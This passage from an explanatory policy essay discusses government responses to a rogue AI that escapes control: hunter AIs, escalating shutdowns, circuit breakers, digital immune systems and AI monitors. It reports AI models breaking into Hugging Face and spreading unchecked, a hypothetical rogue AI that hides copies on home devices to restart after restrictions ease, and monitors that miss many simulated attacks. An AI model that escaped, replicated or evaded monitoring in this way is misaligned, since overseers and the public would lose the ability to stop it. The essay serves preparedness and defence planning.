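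Two of the groups also discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could pose a danger. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment the government needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the question.

Thirty-three of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and only the last run consisted entirely of current and former officials. The exercise also made attribution easier than it has been in some real cases. Participants learned within a week who was responsible, but nobody has publicly established who shut down Mozi in 2023 or who destroyed Windstream's routers that year.

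Releasing a hunter could make it even harder to tell who was responsible. If Chinese investigators found American AI breaking into Chinese computers during such a crisis, they might well think they had found the attacker. Vermeer raises this danger when discussing the nuclear option, but it applies to hunters too. If China then released its own hunter, each country's tool might mistake the other for the rogue AI and try to remove it. The three Claude agents that fought over one program made a similar mistake when they took one another's work for sabotage.

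### Acting alone or by agreement

The best argument for acting alone is that a rogue AI could keep spreading while governments talked. If it doubled every day, three days of negotiation would leave eight times as many copies to remove. Air and colleagues warn that once agents start replicating beyond the machines they were launched on, "there is no single off switch". Companies can also be slow to notice. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly available AI models, they moved around the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

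However, governments may have more time to plan than this suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) expects loss of control to build up gradually rather than happen overnight. The AI-directed worm that Guan and colleagues tested took days to spread through even a small network, though newer models may be faster. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) still describes a full escape as hypothetical.

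Acting alone also risks the unilateralist's curse, in which one overconfident government is enough to release a harmful tool. It may also fail. Gruetzemacher argues that no country could manage a major, widely spread incident without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty. Vermeer looked for options that the United States could take alone, found none reliable, and recommended planning with other countries in advance. With such plans, governments could take many local measures at once, such as cutting power to particular data centres.

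An agreed plan can still be fast. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends preparing emergency procedures beforehand. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher suggests automatic circuit breakers like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. Against an AI that actively resists, he proposes increasingly severe steps, from isolating individual systems to shutting down networks and then power. Each step would need approval from a higher level. A government should take a step only when the harm from the AI is roughly as great as the harm the step would do.

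It is unclear how much approval a hunter would need under this scheme. Gruetzemacher lists "countermeasure AI" among the mildest steps, but a footnote puts Vermeer's tools in the middle group, alongside network shutdowns. The middle group seems to fit software that breaks into strangers' machines better.

Vermeer and Gruetzemacher also disagree about when to use these tools. Vermeer suggests sending in tool AI first and then shutting down parts of the internet to limit further spread. Gruetzemacher would first cut off the computing power, networks or electricity that the rogue AI depends on, and use hunters or vermin mainly to clean up before reconnecting everything. He reasons that the tools can't cut off those supplies quickly enough to stop an emergency.

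Gruetzemacher's order is easier to defend. Once a company has isolated its network, its own staff can install the hunter, so it doesn't have to break in or spread by itself. Most of the objections to Hajime would then not apply. Home devices would still be a problem. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that hides pieces of its model on many of them, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when governments relax their restrictions. Somebody would have to clean those devices, and few owners of infected cameras have ever cleaned them.

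### A digital immune system

Defenders could also install protective AI before anything goes wrong. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of models that learn what normal activity looks like and act when something departs from it. Banks already use models like this to flag suspicious payments within milliseconds. A similar model at an electrical substation could detect unfamiliar programs or odd voltages before they damaged equipment. Nouri also cites a US government competition in which AI systems found and repaired software flaws automatically.

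The operator chooses to install the system and can switch it off, which is its great advantage over a hunter. The system doesn't need to break in, and it can repair flaws before an intruder arrives. But it would reach well-run companies much more easily than neglected devices. Nouri wants the government to help small utilities, schools and local authorities adopt it. Even that help would do little for an old camera that gets no updates and has hardly any spare memory.

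Nouri wants these systems to respond "before humans even know something is wrong", so a false alarm could disrupt a hospital or power station before anyone could object. Nouri recognises that a system with that much access would be an attractive target for a rogue AI, and asks for it to be tested as strictly as other national security equipment.

AI monitors also still miss many attacks. In a test by Anthropic, monitors looked for 40 simulated attacks in each of ten trials. They caught only eight of the attacks in every trial and missed 20 every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the monitors might do better against ordinary misbehaviour. But Anthropic can observe its own agents far more closely than a water company could observe an intruder.

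### Plans in 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up a faster way to stop its own agents. Axios reports that an AI monitor reads their reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to be fully automatic. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. Neither measure would stop a copy of an agent running on someone else's machine if it no longer needed the company's servers or credentials.

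Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has spoken of preparing for similar events outside the company. Governments would have to do most of that work, and their plans are at an early stage. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that British cyber security and AI experts were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Britain is also expanding the use of AI to defend government systems, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses.

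The accounts of Chinese and US emergency planning cited here mention no plan to release AI onto other people's machines. China's national emergency plan has listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks since February 2025, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site. Chinese guidelines also set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. In the United States, The Future Society, an AI policy group, finds that no federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.
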